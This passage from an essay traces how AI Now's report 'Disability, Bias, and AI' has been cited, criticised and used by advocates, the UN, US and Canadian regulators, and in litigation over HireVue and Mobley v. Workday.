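Phutane and colleagues cite the report twice, first for the point that models implicitly treat disability as something to fix. They later quote its statement that researchers "cannot simply add disability as a stand-alone axis of analysis" to support their decision to study disability together with caste and gender. They also rely on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's theory of intersectionality, which describes how forms of discrimination combine, so they might well have designed the study the same way without the report.

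### Why citation counts don't settle it

Crossref, a registry that tracks citations between works with a digital object identifier (DOI), can count citations of journal articles such as Tilmes's. It is much less suited to *Disability, Bias, and AI*, because AI Now published the report on its own website, and neither Newman-Griffis and colleagues nor Kameswaran and colleagues give a DOI for it.

Researchers cite the report in different ways. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give AI Now as the publisher. Kameswaran and colleagues list "AI Now Institute" as if it were a journal, with a volume 8 and an issue 11. Mankoff, Light and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan*, include the 8 but not the 11. Software that matches references automatically may miss some of these citations or count them as different works. Google Scholar handles reports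 better, but it also counts theses and drafts, so its totals would not be comparable with Crossref's. Any count would also give Moharana's passing mention the same weight as Phutane's quotation.

### Criticism of the report

The nearest thing to published criticism is an indirect complaint from Phutane and colleagues that research on ableism in AI, including the report, has concentrated on rich countries and overlooked places such as India, where caste affects who gets hired. This seems a fair description of the report's evidence. AI Now held the workshop in New York, and the report's main legal example is an American statute. The report has some foreign examples, including the French medical cooperative and, according to Gupta's summary, a comparison of autism in Bangladeshi and American children.

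A better reply is that the report's argument about norms does not depend on American law. A model that learns from the majority can fail unusual people as easily in Delhi as in New York. Phutane and colleagues evidently find the report's general approach useful, since they quote it in the same paragraph as the complaint. But its warning about overlapping forms of discrimination does not show how caste affects a disabled candidate's chances, so they had to design their own study to investigate that.

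Developers could also object that the report gives them little to implement. Someone who has to release a speech recogniser next month will get more from Guo's checklist. The best reply is that some decisions come before implementation, such as whether to score a candidate's tone of voice at all. Newman-Griffis and colleagues also show that how a team defines disability can change what it designs. That helps at the start of a project, but it would have been less use to the engineer in Moharana's study, who already knew which data had skewed his model and needed a practical way to correct it.

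The lack of direct criticism probably doesn't mean that everyone agrees with the report. People who measure bias can ignore it, as Panda and colleagues did, and it makes few claims that an experiment could refute. The boldest of these is that no amount of extra data can make a model work for outliers. Kameswaran and colleagues make a similar point when they object that calls for more diverse datasets avoid the question of power. Their objection is a reason to want more than data, but it doesn't address whether more data would make models work for outliers.

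## What use have advocates, regulators and courts made of it?

Several libraries list *Disability, Bias, and AI*, which is the clearest sign that people outside universities use it. Advocacy groups, agencies and courts have since addressed AI and disability, but they have relied mostly on disability law, and it is unclear how much any of them drew on the report. Later events at HireVue, and in a lawsuit against another hiring-software company, Workday, are a better test of whether the report's warnings were right than of its influence.

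### Reading lists

We Count, a collection from the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, lists "Disability, Bias, and AI" under "AI and Disability/Outliers" and rates it as intermediate reading. The Digital Government Hub, a library for public servants, lists it under "Automation + AI". Just Tech, a Social Science Research Council programme for people who study technology, reprints the opening of the report's introduction. Someone at each of these places thought the report worth recommending, but a listing doesn't show that any civil servant opened it. We Count's listing is also not an independent recommendation, because Treviranus, who directs the centre, helped edit the report.

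### Advocates and the United Nations

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, published *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) 13 months after the report. It covers similar ground in a form that employers can use, explaining how hiring tools may affect disabled people, what legal liability employers risk, and what they and their suppliers can do about it. In 2021 CDT made its case to California's Fair Employment and Housing Council, telling it that a third of businesses used AI hiring tools and that one face-recognition program, presumably HireVue's, had analysed over a million people's recorded interviews (CDT, 2021).

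The same organisation later asked disabled people to try digital hiring assessments and describe the experience. Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *Screened Out*, thank a Cynthia Bennett for comments on their draft, probably the Bennett who co-wrote the AI Now report. They also thank Olga Akselrod and Marissa Gerchick of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Moore (2023), in *Testimony of ReNika Moore (ACLU)*, credits Akselrod and Gerchick with help on evidence about automated hiring for a federal agency. Some of these advocates evidently read each other's drafts, so the report might have influenced even papers that never cite it.

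In December 2021, the United Nations published a study of AI by Gerard Quinn, then its independent expert on disabled people's rights (United Nations, 2021). Quinn wrote that "a more focused debate" on the technology's risks to disabled people was urgently needed, much as AI Now had said two years earlier. But he started from a treaty, the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, while Whittaker and colleagues had started from disability studies. He was also more hopeful. According to the European Disability Forum, he concluded that AI can be "a force for good" for disabled people, especially when it serves the convention's aims.

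UN staff cited Quinn's study in their background note for a round table on disability and AI (United Nations, 2025). Officials can press governments harder with a treaty those governments have ratified than with an account of a workshop, so Quinn is likely to remain the usual citation at the UN. The committee that monitors the treaty has also urged the British government to regulate AI in social services more effectively, after a submission from a campaign group, according to Privacy International's *UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*.

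### Guidance in the United States and a standard in Canada

In May 2022 the US Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, told employers that using hiring software could violate disability law. EPIC's *EEOC and DOJ Put Employers on Notice of Algorithmic Discrimination Risks* explains that the EEOC's document covered video interviews, CV screening and software that monitors workers, and described three main mistakes. An employer might refuse an adjustment that would let a disabled person be rated fairly, rely on a tool that screens out disabled people who could do the job, or use a tool that asks about someone's health in a way the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids.

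Whittaker and colleagues had raised versions of the last two problems. They complained that HireVue's patent amounted to diagnosis without consent, which is close to the third problem, and the EEOC showed that existing law might already cover it. They barely discussed the remedy that the first problem suggests. In Trewin's example of the online test, an employer could give more time to the five applicants who use screen readers or magnifiers, without working out whether disabled applicants as a group do worse.

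But applicants can only ask for an adjustment if they know what the software measures. Whittaker and colleagues pointed out that people in a video interview may not realise the employer is using another company's AI to assess them, and cited a new Illinois law that required employers to disclose it.

The EEOC removed its document from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. The document only explained the Americans with Disabilities Act, so employers still have the same obligations. But applicants and small employers no longer have a plain official explanation of those obligations.

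Canada has come closer to what the report called for. In 2025 Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published a standard on accessible and equitable AI, which covers disabled people's part in making these systems as well as how the systems treat them. The standard is voluntary unless the government writes it into regulations. Treviranus helped to develop it and is the most direct link between the report and any official document, though the standard may draw more on her own earlier work than on the report.

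### HireVue after 2019

Pressure on HireVue, a video-interview company, started before AI Now published "Disability, Bias, and AI". Two weeks before publication, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, alleging that HireVue had failed to ensure that its results were accurate, reliable or valid. Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, later described the complaint in testimony to the US House of Representatives.

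AI Now made its firmest demand in a different publication, the *2019 AI Now Report* (2019). That report's first recommendation is that regulators should ban "affect recognition", software that claims to detect emotions or personality, from important decisions such as who gets an interview. A regulator looking for a policy to adopt would have found one more easily there than among the questions in the disability report.

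HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces, saying its language software had improved so much that the visual analysis no longer added anything useful. This explanation fits Whittaker and colleagues' claim that facial movements reveal little about how well someone will do a job, but HireVue did not concede that its earlier scores had been unfair. EPIC, AI Now and the press had all criticised the company by then, and dividing the credit among them would be guesswork. The change removed the problem for someone whose face moves unusually after a stroke, but HireVue still scored what candidates said, which left a problem for anyone whose speech the software transcribes badly.

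In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for a human captioner for her HireVue interview, Intuit refused, and she was later advised to "practice active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in the interview.

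If HireVue is right, the case is about access to the interview and does not confirm that HireVue's scores are biased. It fits a less prominent warning in the report much better. Whittaker and colleagues described how human captioners build a personal dictionary of the names and technical terms each deaf client needs. They objected to companies replacing these captioners with automatic transcription as if the work were only turning sound into text. An applicant who misreads a question because of a bad caption can lose the job even if a person scores the answer.

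### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using Workday's tools and got none of them. Some rejections in the case allegedly came within hours.

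The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with average chances each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of failing 100 times in a row. But few people have average chances, since some jobs attract hundreds of applicants and others only a handful. Mobley's record is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether he was rejected because of race, age, disability or stiff competition.

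Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but she let Mobley argue "disparate impact", which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A disparate-impact claim suits the kind of harm that Whittaker and colleagues described because it doesn't require proof that a developer meant to exclude disabled people.

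#### The disability claims

Mobley's disability claim survived the early attempts to dismiss the case. Lin found the claim of Jill Hughes, who joined later, deficient but allowed her to amend it. Hughes then alleged that hiring software can rely on "proxy indicators" of illness. According to HR Dive, the lawsuit's examples include interruptions in employment and medical leave, which often go with conditions such as cancer.

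Lin refused to dismiss the amended claim on 22 June 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that Workday had objected to Hughes adding a new theory, and that Lin held the theory fell within the permission she had given. She did not decide whether the software does what Hughes alleges. Workday says that its technology looks only at qualifications.

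Whittaker and colleagues worried about software that infers a disability from mouse movements, but Hughes's theory doesn't require the software to identify a disability at all. Suppose an employer has hired few people with a year missing from their CVs, and a model learns to give higher scores to applicants who resemble the existing staff. Someone who spent a year in cancer treatment will get a lower score, even though the model has no category for cancer. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, much as HireVue did. Workday disputes this.

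#### Who has the evidence?

Whittaker and colleagues predicted that rejected candidates would lack the information they needed to sue. Such lawsuits have been rare, and Insurance Journal reports that experts attribute this partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI. Mobley was still able to sue because a plaintiff can begin with plausible allegations. The lack of information has mattered more since then, because he and the other plaintiffs have had to find proof.

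The plaintiffs first asked for data on which groups the people in Workday's bias tests belonged to. Workday replied that none existed, and the Northern District of California accepted this (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for six more months to prepare their case for a class action, complaining that Workday had handed over documents late or incompletely (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026).

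A larger setback came on 29 May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had chosen it and used the test results to give legal advice. Beeler held that Workday did not waive the privilege by saying in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias.

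Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) traces this to Workday's standard contract, under which the employer owns the data. The plaintiffs could demand the data from the employers instead, but some employers told them to ask Workday.

Whittaker and colleagues were right that the people with the evidence would have little reason to share it. But they expected the employer to be the obstacle, and did not foresee that an employer and its supplier could each refer applicants to the other. The ruling on privilege also means that testing may not solve the problem, because a company can test its software thoroughly and still leave rejected applicants with nothing to use in court. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm's blog, advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias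 testing.

Beeler ordered Workday to hand over federal reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. One set, the EEO-1 reports, counts employees by race and sex but not by disability, so it will probably be least useful for the disability claims.

#### The fight over a class action

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue for race, sex, age and disability discrimination on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. More than 15,000 people had already joined a separate group for age claims, which Lin had provisionally approved in May 2025. She has not approved a similar group for disability claims.

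Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

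That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will report rejections wherever they applied. Their accounts can't show whether employers with the AI features rejected a larger share of disabled applicants. That comparison requires applicant data that the employers hold. The argument does show, however, that a rejection through Workday is not in itself a sign that AI was responsible.

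Even with that data, the disability claims would be the hardest to prove. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the records the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Disability is likely to be missing more often, since employers may not ask about it and many applicants do not disclose it. The variety of disabilities could also count against a class action. Cancer treatment may leave a gap in a CV, while deafness or dyslexia may not affect the CV at all, so Workday can argue its software affected these applicants differently. Lin will hear both of Workday's challenges on 9 March 2027.
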